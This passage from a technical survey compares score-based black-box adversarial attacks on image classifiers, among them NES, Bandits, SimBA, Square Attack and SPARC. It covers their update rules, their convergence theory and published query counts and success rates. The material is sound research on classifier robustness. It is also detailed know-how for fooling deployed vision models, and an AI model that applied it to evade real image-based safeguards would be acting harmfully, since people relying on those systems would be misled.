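where $\mathrm{sign}$ replaces each entry of the estimate with $+1$ or $-1$. Every colour value moves by $\eta = 0.01$, whether its estimated slope is large or tiny. The budget is 0.05, so five steps the same way take a value from its original level to the edge of its range. In targeted attacks on 1,000 images with Inception-v3, NES succeeded 99.2% of the time with a median of 11,550 queries, or 231 steps.

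A variant for services that return only the top classes adds an accept-or-reject test to the graded update. The attacker starts from an image of the target class and gradually reduces its distance from the original. At each step, the attacker follows the estimate without taking signs, but keeps the new image only if the target class is still among those returned. Otherwise the attacker tries shorter steps, and if none works, returns to the previous image and relaxes the distance limit. When Ilyas and colleagues let the attacker see only the top class and its score, this variant succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries.

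### Why L-infinity attackers keep only the signs

If the loss is linear, an attacker with an L-infinity budget needs only the signs of the slopes, as with SignHunter. The colour values share an L2 budget, and the best step moves each one in proportion to its slope.

If a linear loss has slopes of $-2$, $0.5$ and $-0.01$ for three colour values, the signed step changes those values by $+0.01$, $-0.01$ and $+0.01$ and lowers the loss by 0.0251. A proportional step with the same L2 norm changes them by about $+0.0168$, $-0.0042$ and $+0.0001$ and lowers the loss by 0.0357. The proportional step is better under an L2 budget, but it exceeds an L-infinity limit of 0.01 per step because it changes the first value too much.

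Signed steps also limit the damage from a bad estimate. ZOsignSGD resembles NES but uses one-sided differences. According to *ZO-AdaMM* (2019), ZOsignSGD was designed to use signs so that it would be more robust to errors in random gradient estimates. If noise makes one slope look a hundred times too steep, a proportional step puts most of its movement into that value, while a signed step moves it by the usual amount. However, signed steps also move values whose slopes are too small to measure, about half of them in the wrong direction.

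The size of each response still affects the signs. Suppose an attacker tries two directions. The first raises a certain colour value and lowers the loss by 0.1. The second lowers that value by the same amount and lowers the loss by 0.01. The weighted average favours raising the value, whereas a count of successes would be tied. NES and ZOsignSGD therefore count as graded attacks, although only their measurements are graded and the steps have a fixed size. (*Sign-OPT* (2019), a label-only attack, takes the sign of each difference before averaging.)

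Signed steps remain common. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the attacker changes the internal representation from which an image generator produces a picture, rather than the pixels. The paper's versions of NES, ZOsignSGD and Bandits all finish with a signed step.

### Bandits: carrying the estimate forward

NES makes a new gradient estimate at every step and discards the old one. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) argues that NES is close to the best possible method if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. The proof bounds the gap between NES and the best estimator, but for 100 queries on an ImageNet-sized input, the calculated bound is larger than any gap that could occur. The claim is still plausible because random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular,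 so they rarely give the same information.

An attacker still knows something about the gradient. *Prior Convictions* found that the true gradients at successive NES steps typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar slopes. The paper's attack, Bandits, uses both facts.

The attacker keeps a vector $v$, its current estimate of the direction that lowers the loss. At each step it draws a random direction $w$ and queries two images, one shifted along $v + \delta w$ and the other along $v - \delta w$. It then corrects the estimate:

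$$v \leftarrow v - \kappa\,\frac{f\big(x + \mu(v + \delta w)\big) - f\big(x + \mu(v - \delta w)\big)}{\delta\mu}\,w$$

Here $\delta$ sets how far the two trial directions differ from $v$, and $\kappa$ sets how strong the correction is. If adding $w$ gives a lower loss than subtracting it, $v$ turns towards $w$, and it turns further when the difference in loss is larger. This formula is for L2 attacks. The L-infinity version uses a related update that keeps every entry of $v$ between $-1$ and $1$.

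Each step takes only two queries because the attacker corrects an existing estimate instead of building a new one. For each colour, all the pixels in a 6-by-6 tile share one entry in $v$, so the attacker has about one thirty-sixth as many entries to estimate.

The attacker then moves the image along $v$. Under an L-infinity budget, it takes a signed step of 0.01 in each colour value. Under an L2 budget, it scales $v$ so that the whole step has length 0.5. The estimate determines how this movement is divided among the colour values, but a steeper loss doesn't make the whole step longer.

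| Attack | What sets the direction | What sets the length |
|---|---|---|
| ZOO with Adam | Running average of slopes for each chosen value | A fixed factor, reduced when a value's slopes are inconsistent |
| ZOO with Newton's method | Slope of each chosen value | Slope divided by curvature |
| NES, L-infinity | Signs of an average over random directions | Fixed, 0.01 per value |
| ZOsignSGD | Signs of an average over random directions | Fixed by the attacker |
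| Bandits, L-infinity | Signs of the carried estimate | Fixed, 0.01 per value |
| Bandits, L2 | The carried estimate | Fixed, 0.5 for the whole image |

*Prior Convictions* compared NES with two versions of Bandits on Inception-v3, using 10,000 images and a limit of 10,000 queries each. These are the results for untargeted L-infinity attacks:

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries, own successes | Mean queries, images on which NES succeeded |
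|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits without tiles | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits with tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

Carrying the estimate forward halved the failures, and tiling more than halved them again. The version without tiles appears slightly slower than NES in the third column only because it also succeeded on harder images. All three attacks take signed steps, so the gains come from better estimates of the direction, not from a better way of setting the step length. But in L2 attacks on VGG-16, Bandits with tiles failed on more images than NES (17.2% versus 11.6%), although both used settings chosen on Inception-v3.

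### How accurate does the estimate have to be?

*Prior Convictions* also tested how many of the gradient's signs an attacker needs to get right. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, the experimenters computed the true gradient, gave a randomly chosen share of the colour values the correct sign and set the rest at random. They then moved every value by 0.05 in a single step. When 20% of the signs were deliberately set correctly, the classifier misclassified more than 60% of the images.

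The random 80% of the signs are right half the time, so about 60% of all the signs were correct in this test. In a linear approximation, the right and wrong guesses cancel on average, so the step achieves a fifth of the loss reduction available with perfect signs. That was enough for most images because the step changed every colour value by the full budget.

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran a similar test on ImageNet, CIFAR10 and MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When they set the correct signs for the 30% of values with the steepest slopes, each dataset's classifier misclassified about 70% of images.

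An attack can therefore work without an accurate slope for each value, as long as the signs are right somewhat more often than wrong over a very large number of values, especially those with steep slopes. This is why attackers can use a crude probe and discard the magnitudes at the end. Chen and colleagues likewise note that ZOO can succeed without very accurate estimates.

Even a rough gradient estimate can take many queries. An attacker who measured a random fifth of Inception-v3's input colour values one at a time would need about 53,600 queries, far more than the NES median for the harder, targeted attack. NES works with much less accurate estimates. If the gradient's values roughly follow a bell curve, an estimate from 25 directions gets only about 50.3% of the signs right. The attacker compensates by taking hundreds of steps, so the total number of queries depends on how much progress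 each query produces as well as on the accuracy of any one estimate.

The experiment covers untargeted attacks on ordinary classifiers with a fairly large budget. A smaller budget or a less sensitive model reduces the gain from perfect signs, and a fifth of that gain may then be too little for the attack to succeed.

### SPARC: more change where the model is more sensitive

An attacker can also measure the importance of whole regions and use it to plan the perturbation. *SPARC* (Ho, Nguyen and Le, ESANN, April 2026) divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The attacker hides random sets of superpixels and queries the model each time. For each superpixel, the attacker then averages the true class's score over the queries in which that superpixel stayed visible. A high average marks the superpixel as important.

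In the untargeted attack, importance decides both which regions the attacker tries and how far it moves them. It works from the most important superpixels downwards, in groups of at least two or 5% of the total, until the model errs. It also divides a budget for the total absolute change, $B$, according to importance. If superpixel $k$ has a share $w_k$ of the importance and contains $n_k$ pixels, each pixel in it changes by

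$$\frac{B\,w_k}{n_k}$$

With $B = 20$, the value in the paper, a superpixel with 1,000 pixels and a share of 0.2 changes by 0.004 per pixel, and one with 200 pixels and a share of 0.1 changes by 0.01 per pixel. The less important superpixel changes more per pixel because it is smaller, although its total change is half as large. If this first pass fails, the attacker makes stronger changes to the most important 5% of superpixels.

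SPARC's importance differs from local sensitivity because the attacker measures it by hiding large parts of the image, a much bigger change than a finite-difference probe. The result shows which parts of the image support the true class, but not whether making a region lighter or darker would lower the score. The targeted attack instead gets its directions from differences between the original and images of the target class.

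Ho and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images that Inception-v3 classified correctly. The query counts include the ones used to measure importance.

| Untargeted attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Mean L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC | 99.6% | 72 | 2.62 |
| SimBA | 99.0% | 1,433 | 3.96 |
| Square Attack | 92.9% | 1,100 | 5.00 |

In targeted attacks, SPARC averaged 1,614 queries and a perturbation L2 norm of 0.48, but succeeded on only 65.7% of images. SimBA succeeded on 74.4% and Square Attack on 78.0%, and both used more queries and larger perturbations.

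The untargeted result is impressive, but it doesn't show how much the graded lengths contribute. SPARC also changes whole superpixels together and tries the important ones first, and either could account for much of the improvement. Ho and colleagues don't report a version that keeps the same regions and order but changes every pixel by the same amount.

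## Which rule should make more progress per query in theory?

A mathematical model can isolate the effect of the decision rule by changing only the rule and keeping the loss and the random directions the same for both attackers. Comparisons of complete attacks can't isolate this effect. Optimisation theorists have analysed both rules with such models, mostly without attacks in mind.

### SimBA as a three-point search

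SimBA closely resembles the stochastic three points method (STP), which Bergou, Gorbunov and Richtárik introduced in *Stochastic Three Points Method for Unconstrained Smooth Minimization* (2019). At each iteration, STP draws a random direction $u$ and compares the loss at three points: the current one, a step of length $\mu$ forwards and a step of length $\mu$ backwards. It moves to the best of the three:

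$$x_{t+1} = \underset{z \,\in\, \{x_t,\; x_t + \mu u,\; x_t - \mu u\}}{\arg\min} f(z)$$

*Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021) proves that a slightly modified SimBA is the same algorithm as STP. SimBA draws a direction $q$, tries $x_t + \mu q$ and $x_t - \mu q$, and stays at $x_t$ if neither is better, so it chooses among the same three points as STP. The loss at $x_t$ is already available from the previous iteration, so each iteration takes two new queries, and $2B$ queries give $B$ iterations of STP.

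The proof needs two modifications. The first is that the attacker always queries both signs, whereas the original SimBA skips the minus candidate if the plus candidate lowers the loss. If the loss curves upwards along $q$, both versions pick the same point, because the losses at the two candidates average at least $f(x_t)$ and so at most one can be below $f(x_t)$. The original SimBA uses fewer queries to get there. If the loss curves downwards, both candidates may lower the loss, and the original SimBA may accept the one that lowers it less.

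The second modification is to draw directions with replacement, so the same direction can come up twice. Repeats matter little in a short attack on single pixel values, because 1,000 draws from the 150,528 values of an ImageNet input would include only about three. They matter more for the smaller set of low-frequency waves. Drawing with replacement also removes the guarantee that the L2 norm stays below $\mu\sqrt{T}$.

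The equivalence lets SimBA borrow STP's convergence proofs, which assume that the loss is smooth. Here "smooth" means that the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, so $L$ limits the curvature. If $s$ is the slope along $u$, a step of length $\mu$ in the better of the two directions gives

$$f(x_{t+1}) \le f(x_t) - \mu|s| + \tfrac{1}{2}L\mu^2$$

The second term is the gain from the slope and the third is the most that curvature can take back. Averaging over random directions gives the expected progress per iteration. For single-pixel directions, Alfarra and colleagues conclude that the attacker reaches a point where the absolute slopes of all $d$ colour values are expected to sum to less than $\rho$ after

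$$B > \frac{f(x_0) - f_*}{\left(\frac{\rho}{d} - \frac{L\mu}{2}\right)\mu}$$

iterations, provided that $\mu$ is below $\rho/(dL)$. Here $f_*$ is a lower bound on the loss.

They call this the minimum query budget SimBA requires. They use it to argue that their defence, which shifts each input towards higher confidence before classifying it, makes SimBA need more queries. But the theorem only shows that this many iterations are enough. SimBA may finish much sooner, so a larger bound for the defended model doesn't prove that the attack takes longer.

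The bound also guarantees only a small gradient, which doesn't imply the misclassification an attacker wants. If a classifier gives the true class a probability of almost exactly 1 at the original image, the gradient of that probability can be tiny there, and the guarantee then holds before the attack has made any progress.

### Published convergence rates

*Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions* (Nesterov and Spokoiny, 2017) gives the standard analysis of the graded rule. The rates used here come from an earlier version with the same title (Nesterov, 2011). The method applies the basic graded update along a random direction $u$ whose entries are drawn from a normal distribution. The proofs for smooth losses set the factor $\eta$ to $1/(4(d+4)L)$.

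The table compares the iteration counts from the two sets of proofs, without constants. A convex loss never rises above the straight line between any two points on its graph, so it has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck. A strongly convex loss also curves upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

| Assumed loss | Goal | STP | Random gradient-free descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Gradient norm below $\rho$ | $d/\rho^2$ | $d/\rho^2$ |
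| Smooth and convex | Loss within $\rho$ of its minimum | $d/\rho$ | $d/\rho$, or $d/\sqrt{\rho}$ if accelerated |
| Smooth and strongly convex | Loss within $\rho$ of its minimum | $d\log(1/\rho)$ | $d\log(1/\rho)$ |

Apart from the accelerated version, the two methods have the same rates. Both take about $d$ times as many iterations as gradient descent with the true gradient, because the slope along a random direction is usually a small fraction of the slope along the gradient, averaging about 0.2% on an ImageNet-sized input.

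However, STP achieves some of these rates only by borrowing from the graded rule. With a fixed step size, Bergou and colleagues get an extra factor of $\log(1/\rho)$ in the convex case, and they have to choose the step size to suit the target accuracy. They remove the extra factor by making the step proportional either to the gap between the current loss and its minimum, which an attacker usually doesn't know, or to a measured slope. The second version measures the slope with a small probe, sets the step length to the slope divided by $L$, and keeps the best of the usual three points. The step is graded, but the method can still reject it. The strongly convex rate also relies on a changing step length. *On the Almost Sure Convergence of the Stochastic Three Points Algorithm* (2025) also uses measured slopes for that case, and adds guarantees that hold for almost every run rather than only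 on average.

The accelerated method gives the graded rule a theoretical advantage. It combines each new slope measurement with information from earlier steps, and for a convex loss it needs on the order of $d/\sqrt{\rho}$ iterations. None of Bergou and colleagues' rates for STP matches this.

The constants don't settle which of the plain methods is faster. For a smooth loss without convexity, let $\Delta$ be the gap between the starting loss and its lower bound. Nesterov's proof gives about $8dL\Delta/\rho^2$ iterations when the probe is very small. Bergou and colleagues' proof, with the best fixed step and uniformly random directions, gives about $12.6\,dL\Delta/\rho^2$. But their proof uses half the true value for the average slope along a random direction. Correcting this reduces their bound to about $3.1\,dL\Delta/\rho^2$, which reverses the ranking. Both bounds are also worst-case results.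 This kind of theory counts the evaluations needed for the hardest function in a class, as Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Look Inside the Black Box*, and a particular classifier may be much easier.

Bergou and colleagues also compared the methods on 34 standard optimisation problems with 2 to 100 variables. STP used the fewest function evaluations on about 40% of them, compared with less than 5% for random gradient-free descent. On another test function, STP's advantage grew with the number of variables. But the comparison may have been unfair. According to the paper's description, the graded method used directions of length 1 but kept the $1/(4(d+4))$ step size, which Nesterov derived for directions of length about $\sqrt{d}$. The direction's length affects both the slope estimate and the distance moved, so the steps would have been about $d$ times shorter than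 intended. This could explain why the gap widened in higher dimensions.

### How much can one direction gain?

Since the published bounds are too loose to rank the rules, it helps to work out the average gain exactly for one simple loss. The calculation that follows is original, not a published result. Assume that the loss has the same curvature $L$ in every direction. Moving a distance $a$ downhill along a direction with slope $s$ then lowers the loss by exactly

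$$a|s| - \tfrac{1}{2}La^2$$

Assume also that slopes along random directions are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. This is a good approximation for uniformly random directions in a high-dimensional space. All gains below are in units of $\sigma^2/L$.

An ideal graded attacker measures the slope $s$ exactly and moves by $|s|/L$, the distance at which the loss stops falling. This lowers the loss by $s^2/(2L)$. The average of $s^2$ is $\sigma^2$, so the average gain is $\sigma^2/(2L)$, or 0.5 in units of $\sigma^2/L$. A real attacker estimates the slope with a probe of length $t$. By Bergou and colleagues' bound, the error in this estimate reduces the gain by at most $Lt^2/8$.

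Now suppose the attacker always moves the same distance $a$ downhill, whether or not this lowers the loss. The average size of a normally distributed slope is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about $0.80\sigma$. The average gain is largest at $a = 0.80\sigma/L$, where it is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32.

An accept-or-reject attacker can refuse the move if it would raise the loss, which happens when $|s|$ is less than $La/2$. Let $b = La/(2\sigma)$, let $\phi$ be the density of the standard normal distribution, and let $Q(b)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $b$. The average gain is then

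$$4b\,\big[\phi(b) - b\,Q(b)\big]$$

This reaches its maximum of about 0.405 at $b = 0.61$, or $a = 1.22\sigma/L$. The attacker can therefore use a longer step, because rejecting bad steps avoids the losses it would cause along flat directions. About 54% of directions pass the test.

The fixed step gains almost as much as the graded one on directions of typical steepness. For a slope of $\sigma$, it gains 0.48 out of a possible 0.50. It falls further short on steeper or shallower directions, gaining 1.70 out of 2.00 for a slope of $2\sigma$ and nothing out of 0.125 for a slope of $0.5\sigma$, where the attacker has to reject the step.

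### How much does each query gain?

At the fixed step that gains the most per direction, the plus candidate passes 27% of the time. Otherwise the attacker also queries minus, so each direction takes an average of 1.73 queries and the gain is 0.234 per query. With a slightly shorter step of $1.11\sigma/L$, the plus candidate passes more often, and the gain per query reaches its maximum of about 0.235. The graded attacker takes two queries per direction and gains 0.25 per query. With perfect tuning and one direction at a time, the graded rule therefore gains only about 6% more per query.

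The advantage grows if the graded attacker measures several directions before moving. With $q$ perpendicular directions, the $q$ probes share one query at the current point, and a single combined step collects the gains from all of them. The gain per query is

$$\frac{0.5q}{q+1}$$

This is 0.25 for one direction, 0.42 for five and 0.48 for 25. With many directions, the graded attacker makes about twice as much progress per query as the accept-or-reject attacker.

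Two-sided differences, such as those in NES, don't have this advantage. They have no shared query, so the gain stays at 0.25 per query however many directions the attacker measures. (The calculation doesn't cover the signed steps that NES takes under an L-infinity budget.)

The accept-or-reject result depends on how the slopes vary. If every direction is equally steep, one fixed length is ideal for all of them, and the attacker gains 0.5 per direction in 1.5 queries, or 0.33 per query, compared with 0.25 for the single-direction graded attacker. If the slopes follow a Laplace distribution, which has more very flat and very steep directions than a normal one, the accept-or-reject figure falls to about 0.20. The graded figure stays at 0.25 in both cases because it depends only on the average squared slope.

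### What happens if the step size is wrong?

Both attackers need to know something about the curvature to choose the best step. The next table shows the effect of making both step sizes too small or too large by the same factor. The graded attacker measures one direction at a time and multiplies the ideal step by that factor.

| Step size, relative to the best | Accept-or-reject, per direction | Accept-or-reject, per query | Graded, per direction | Graded, per query |
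|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.200 | 0.128 | 0.219 | 0.109 |
| 1/2 | 0.324 | 0.200 | 0.375 | 0.188 |
| 1 | 0.405 | 0.234 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.261 | 0.138 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.096 | 0.049 | −1.500 | −0.750 |

If the step size is twice or half the best value, the accept-or-reject attacker makes more progress per query. At three times the best value, it still lowers the loss by about 0.10 per direction, while the graded attacker raises it by 1.5. Measuring many directions at once helps the graded attacker only to a limited extent, since it still falls behind once its step is about 1.8 times too long.

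The rules respond differently to steps that are too long because a graded step overshoots by the same proportion in every direction, whether flat or steep. The fixed step of an accept-or-reject rule may be too long for most directions but still suit the steepest. At three times the best length, about 7% of directions pass the test, and those provide all the progress.

A graded attacker can also reject steps that raise the loss, without extra queries. It already has to query its new position to measure the next slope, so it can compare the loss there with the previous loss and go back if the loss has risen. At three times the ideal step, it would reject every move and make no progress until it shortened the step. The top-class version of NES also shortens steps that fail its test.

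A graded attacker who doesn't know the curvature is safer taking steps that are too short than too long. Nesterov's step size is effectively a quarter of the ideal one in this model, which gives 44% of the best gain. The slowdown was greater on a less regular test function, whose curvature varies between directions. Counting $d$ random steps as one unit, the random method needed about 31,055 units to reach the highest accuracy tested, while ordinary gradient descent needed 7,654 steps. Nesterov suggests that the cautious step size explains this factor of four, but keeps it because the theory doesn't justify a longer step.

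The graded rule's sensitivity to the scale of the scores is a tuning error of the same kind. Multiplying the scores by ten also multiplies $L$ and $\sigma$ by ten. The best fixed step depends on $\sigma/L$, so it stays the same, but a proportional step becomes ten times too long.

### Which assumptions fail in a real attack?

A classifier's loss is rarely as smooth as the proofs require. Many image classifiers use a function that returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so their gradients jump where an input to that function crosses zero. The margin loss adds another kink wherever the highest-scoring wrong class changes. Because of these kinks, no finite $L$ holds everywhere, although small steps may seldom meet a kink that causes problems.

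The guarantees get much weaker without smoothness. For convex losses with kinks, Nesterov's bound for finite differences grows with $d^2$. For losses that are neither smooth nor convex, it grows with $d^3$ and only guarantees a small gradient for a blurred version of the loss. The survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) calls this "perhaps the first" worst-case result for such functions. On an ImageNet-sized input, $d^3$ is about $3.4 \times 10^{15}$, while real attacks often succeed within a few thousand queries. The gap is partly because an attacker only has to lower the loss enough to cross the decision boundary, not minimise it.

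Curvature also varies between directions. A random direction usually has roughly average curvature, but the gradient may point along a much more curved one. A graded attacker who combines many measurements steps in a direction closer to the gradient, so the combined step can overshoot even if each separate step would have been safe. The gain per query then no longer follows the $0.5q/(q+1)$ formula. An accept-or-reject attacker tests each step before taking the next, so it can reject a step that doesn't help when added to the earlier ones.

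Both $\sigma$ and $L$ can also change during an attack. If the attack loss is the true class's probability, the slopes may be small while the model is confident and steeper near the decision boundary. A fixed step chosen at the start may then be too short later. A graded step lengthens with the slope, but the factor that multiplies the slope may become too large if the curvature also rises.

Neither the model nor the STP proofs include the perturbation budget, although Nesterov's result for convex losses with kinks allows projection onto a convex set, which covers both L2 and L-infinity budgets. Under a tight budget, the attacker may reach the limit long before curvature matters. SimBA's measurements suggest that its steps are already short enough that curvature matters little. One sign or the other worked for 98% of its low-frequency waves, whereas the model's best step would work for only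 54% of directions.

If the loss is almost linear within an L2 budget, progress depends on how the attacker divides a limited total length among the directions. Suppose both attackers use the same $q$ perpendicular directions, with normally distributed slopes. The graded attacker takes longer steps in steeper directions, while the accept-or-reject attacker takes equal steps. Equal steps achieve $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 80%, of the graded attacker's reduction in loss. The accept-or-reject attacker also uses about 1.5 queries per direction, compared with just over one for a graded attacker using a large batch of one-sided differences.

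Graded step lengths have no benefit under a tight L-infinity budget, because an attacker facing a nearly linear loss needs only the sign of each slope. A step of $|s|/L$ either stops short of the limit or overshoots it and gets clipped. If the attacker tests values one at a time, SimBA finds each sign in 1.5 queries on average, and a one-sided difference takes just over one. The accept-or-reject attacker also needs only one query per value if it trusts the linear approximation and assumes that subtracting will work whenever adding fails.

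Random directions that change the whole image are harder to analyse under this budget. Once many values have reached their limits, clipping cancels part of every new step, so the image no longer moves in the direction whose slope the attacker measured. A graded attacker who measures the slope before clipping may therefore expect an improvement that the clipped step doesn't deliver. An accept-or-reject attacker avoids this problem by clipping the candidate before querying it, because it then measures the effect of the exact move it would make.

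## What do measurements on undefended models show?

SimBA and Square Attack both appeared in 2019, and each needed far fewer queries than the attacks of the time that used graded updates. Researchers still use both as baselines, although the original comparisons are now mainly of historical interest.

### SimBA against NES and Bandits

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* tested SimBA on ResNet-50 with 1,000 ImageNet images that the classifier got right before the attack. The attacker could try up to 10,000 directions per image. The median untargeted attack took 944 queries with single-pixel directions and 582 with low-frequency waves. The means are higher because a few images took very many queries. (For the low-frequency version, the paper's text gives a mean of 1,232 instead of the 1,283 in its table.)

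| Untargeted attack | Decision rule | Mean queries | Mean L2 norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Graded | 28,174 | 8.27 | 85.4% |
| Bandits | Graded | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
| SimBA, pixels | Accept-or-reject | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA, low-frequency | Accept-or-reject | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

The gap was smaller in targeted attacks. SimBA with pixel directions averaged 7,899 queries and succeeded on every image, while NES averaged 20,614 and succeeded on 98.7%. For targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the paper reports a mean of 322 queries for SimBA and cites 259 for AutoZOOM, a graded attack that searches a compressed version of the image. AutoZOOM's perturbations were larger, with a mean L2 norm of 3.53 compared with 2.04 for SimBA.

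SimBA looks better in the untargeted table partly because the attacks had different limits on perturbation size. At a step size of 0.2, SimBA's 10,000 steps can produce an L2 norm of up to 20. Bandits' mean norm of 5.00 suggests that it had a limit of 5 and reached it on nearly every image. A single signed step of NES usually moves every colour value by 0.01. On an ImageNet input, that step has an L2 norm of 3.9, about the same as SimBA's average perturbation. If the experimenters kept this default step size, NES was almost certain to do badly on average L2 norm.

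### Square Attack against later attacks

Andriushchenko and colleagues limited every attack to 10,000 queries and either an L-infinity budget of 0.05 or an L2 budget of 5. They used 1,000 ImageNet images and three classifiers.

One of the competitors, from *Yet another but more efficient black-box adversarial attack* (Meunier, Atif and Teytaud, 2019), uses an optimiser called CMA-ES. The attacker draws a group of candidates at random, ranks them by loss, and draws the next group from closer to the best ones. CMA-ES falls between accept-or-reject rules and graded updates because it uses the order of the losses but not their sizes.

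These are the L-infinity results, with means over successful attacks only:

| Attack | Decision rule | Mean queries, Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | Graded | 957 | 727 | 394 | 3.4% |
| CMA-ES | Ranking | 630 | 270 | 219 | 0.8% |
| SignHunter | Accept-or-reject | 471 | 129 | 95 | 1.0% |
| Square Attack | Accept-or-reject | 197 | 73 | 31 | 0.3% |

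Andriushchenko and colleagues claim that Square Attack needs 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than SignHunter, the best earlier L-infinity attack. SignHunter also accepts or rejects each change, so the difference can't come from the decision rule. Square Attack needed 5 to 13 times fewer queries than Bandits.

The L2 results are less one-sided. The last column of the next table covers only images on which all three attacks succeeded. Each cell lists the values for Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, in that order.

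| Attack | Decision rule | Failure rate | Mean queries, own successes | Mean queries, shared successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | Graded | 9.8% / 6.8% / 10.2% | 1,486 / 939 / 511 | 536 / 635 / 398 |
| SimBA, low-frequency | Accept-or-reject | 35.5% / 12.7% / 7.9% | 651 / 582 / 452 | 647 / 563 / 421 |
| Square Attack | Accept-or-reject | 7.1% / 0.7% / 0.8% | 1,100 / 616 / 377 | 352 / 287 / 217 |

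SimBA and Bandits needed similar numbers of queries on the shared images, with Bandits needing fewer on two classifiers and SimBA fewer on the third. SimBA also succeeds less often when held to the same budget as the other attacks. Its low-frequency version uses about 1.5 queries per step and reaches an L2 norm of 5 after roughly 940 queries. Under this budget, it failed almost twice as often as Bandits on ResNet-50.

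The two papers also report different results for Bandits itself. On ResNet-50, one reports a success rate of 80.5% with a mean of 5,251 queries, and the other reports 93.2% with a mean of 939. The means differ by a factor of 5.6, which is more than SimBA's original advantage over Bandits. Different query limits or ways of counting failures could explain these differences.

### How much depends on the proposals?

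Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested several versions of Square Attack on ResNet-50 with an L-infinity budget of 0.05. The versions used the same acceptance test but different candidate perturbations. Every version succeeded on every image, so the averages cover the same images.

| Pixels changed | Signs | Starting point | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Random for each value | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
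| Scattered | Random for each value | Random | 393 | 132 |
| Scattered | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Random for each value | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Gathering the same number of changed pixels into a square reduced the mean number of queries from 339 to 73, a factor of 4.6 that comes entirely from the shape of the proposal. Using one sign per colour within the square, instead of a separate sign for each value, reduced the mean from 153 to 73.

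Even the slowest version of Square Attack needed fewer queries than Bandits, which averaged 727 on the same classifier. The accept-or-reject rule may not explain this gap, because the two attacks also use the perturbation budget differently. Each Square Attack candidate moves the values it changes straight to the edge of the budget, while Bandits gets there in small steps.

Changing only SimBA's proposals, from pixels to low-frequency waves, reduced its median query count by 38%. Yang and colleagues also saved queries by using a surrogate model to choose pixels. Meunier and colleagues found that an accept-or-reject search worked better when it drew its changes from a distribution that produces very large values more often than a bell curve does.

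The attacks also use different losses. Tariolle and Yger suggest that the estimate Bandits carries forward keeps it moving in a consistent direction, much as the margin loss does for Square Attack. If so, a comparison that uses the same loss for every attack could still favour one of them.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) compares seven general-purpose optimisers that work with a population of candidates. Four are versions of differential evolution, which creates a candidate by combining existing ones and keeps it only if it is at least as good as the one it would replace. The others are a genetic algorithm, Grey Wolf Optimizer and INFO. The attacks targeted ResNet-18 on ImageNet and a smaller network on CIFAR-10. Each run used 500 candidates for up to 500 iterations, a maximum of about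 250,000 queries.

With an L-infinity budget of 0.01, no optimiser fooled the ImageNet classifier. With a budget of 0.1 and a small penalty on the size of the perturbation, the genetic algorithm and Grey Wolf Optimizer succeeded on 90% of images, differential evolution and its variants on 80%, and INFO on 50%. These perturbations were large. The genetic algorithm's had a mean L2 norm of about 21, more than four times the usual budget of 5.

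The four versions of differential evolution all use the same acceptance rule, but their success rates on CIFAR-10 were between 38% and 60% with the same budget and penalty. The test doesn't include SimBA, Square Attack or any attack that estimates a gradient, so it can't rank the two decision rules.

In many of the runs, the decision rule hardly mattered. Without the size penalty, almost every success came in the first iteration, which means random starting noise had already fooled the classifier. The paper calls these counts queries, but values of exactly 1 suggest they are iterations of 500 candidates. The ImageNet sample also seems small, because all the success rates are multiples of 5%, as they would be with 20 images.

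Zarzecki and Arabas also ran a simple accept-or-reject search on the same images with many random seeds. Different seeds led to different perturbations, from which Zarzecki and Arabas conclude that the loss has many local optima. But such a search stops changing new pixels once the classifier makes a mistake, so it could end at different points even if the loss were linear. The variation is still a reason to run each attack several times per image, because one attack can look better by luck in a single run.

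Chen and colleagues (2026) ran six score-based attacks inside one diffusion-based method, which allows a closer comparison. A diffusion model, which creates an image by removing noise in steps, reconstructs the original photograph. During the last few steps, the attacker uses one of the six attacks to alter the model's internal representation of the image. The attacker does this six times, with 60 or 120 queries each time, for a maximum of 360 or 720 per image.

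Chen and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images and eleven undefended classifiers, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. The classifiers' accuracy averaged 89.4% before the attack. The table shows accuracy after the attack, so lower is better for the attacker. A higher LPIPS means the altered image looks more different from the original.

| Attack | Decision rule | Values changed per query | Accuracy, up to 360 queries | Accuracy, up to 720 queries | LPIPS, up to 360 queries |
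|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | Graded | All | 21.3% | 12.1% | 0.108 |
| SignHunter | Accept-or-reject | All | 22.5% | 14.3% | 0.151 |
| NES | Graded | All | 24.2% | 12.6% | 0.109 |
| Bandits | Graded | All | 26.6% | 16.7% | 0.142 |
| Square Attack | Accept-or-reject | One square | 37.7% | 24.1% | 0.109 |
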